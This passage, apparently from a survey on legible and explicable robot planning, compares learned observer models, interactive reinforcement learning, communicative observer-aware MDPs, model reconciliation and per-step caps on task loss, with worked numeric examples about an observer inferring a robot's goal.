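Another option is to train a model of what people find explicable on their own labels, as in *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. In user studies with a simulated car and a physical delivery robot, people gave plans made with this approach higher explicability scores than the optimal ones. Training requires labels from the same kind of task, and an average over many people may not describe any individual. In Milli and Dragan's data, the best estimates of how much individuals were teaching fell into two loose clusters, while a single value for the whole group lay halfway between the extremes.

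Busch and colleagues avoid a fixed observer model. According to Faria and colleagues, the robot in that work uses reinforcement learning to become more legible over repeated interactions with a person, and can transfer this behaviour to other tasks. It must first train with a human partner, and may be hard to read during that phase. The partner learns too, so some of the improvement may come from conventions that a stranger would not understand.

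Bied and Chetouani similarly bring an observer into interactive reinforcement learning. Persiani and Hellström object that this method works only for agents with a goal location and requires a measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for a robot arm but can be difficult elsewhere. Their own method allows the observer's Q-values to differ from the agent's, but both of their experiments used the same Q-values for the two. They also note that a simple observer model is easier to keep consistent with a person's actual expectations, while a detailed one can simulate their inferences more closely.

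A learned observer model can also become outdated, because people pick up a robot's habits within minutes. According to Goyal and colleagues, Fujioka and colleagues handle this by estimating a person's understanding during the encounter and adapting the robot's signals. This works only if the person reacts visibly, for instance by stepping aside, and a passive observer in an OAMDP never does.

### Telling people, and limiting the loss

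A message can correct some errors that movement would make worse. Suppose goal A is green while B and C are both blue, and the observer responds to messages as in the communicative OAMDP, so that "green" multiplies the odds of A against each blue goal by 4. If the agent goes straight and sends "green", the observer's belief in A rises to 0.74, even though the planner's model omits C. After a left move, the same message raises it only to 0.58. The message works because it describes the goal directly, without relying on the list of alternatives.

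A message helps only if the observer hears, understands and trusts it. If she thinks false messages are as common as true ones, she learns nothing from a message such as "green". Yammanuru and colleagues describe a method by Dadvar and colleagues that treats people as "noisy sensors", who may miss or misunderstand a signal, and searches for the best combination of messages and movement. The planner then needs estimates of how often each failure occurs, which are further assumptions about the observer.

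When the robot and the observer disagree about the world, the robot can explain the difference. In the example with the rubble, telling the observer that the other two ways are blocked would keep her belief at 0.50 after the left move, which is correct. In *model reconciliation*, an explanation like this changes the person's model so that the robot's plan makes sense in it. To choose the explanation, the robot has to know what she is missing. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds that the two need a shared vocabulary, which many machine learning systems lack because their internal concepts don't correspond to human ones.

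A cap on task loss requires no knowledge of the observer. In the running example, a per-step limit of δ = 0.9 prevents the agent from going left, so it loses no points from the wrong β or the missing goal. With δ = 1, the agent can still make the misleading move, but it loses only one point.

The cap limits only lost reward, so the observer can still form false beliefs. Suppose there are two equally good routes to A and the planner chooses the one that makes least sense for B. If that route is also the best way to C, the observer will wrongly infer C even with δ = 0. A pedestrian who misreads a car like this could step into the road, and the planner would not have accounted for that risk because it assumes she does not react to what she sees.
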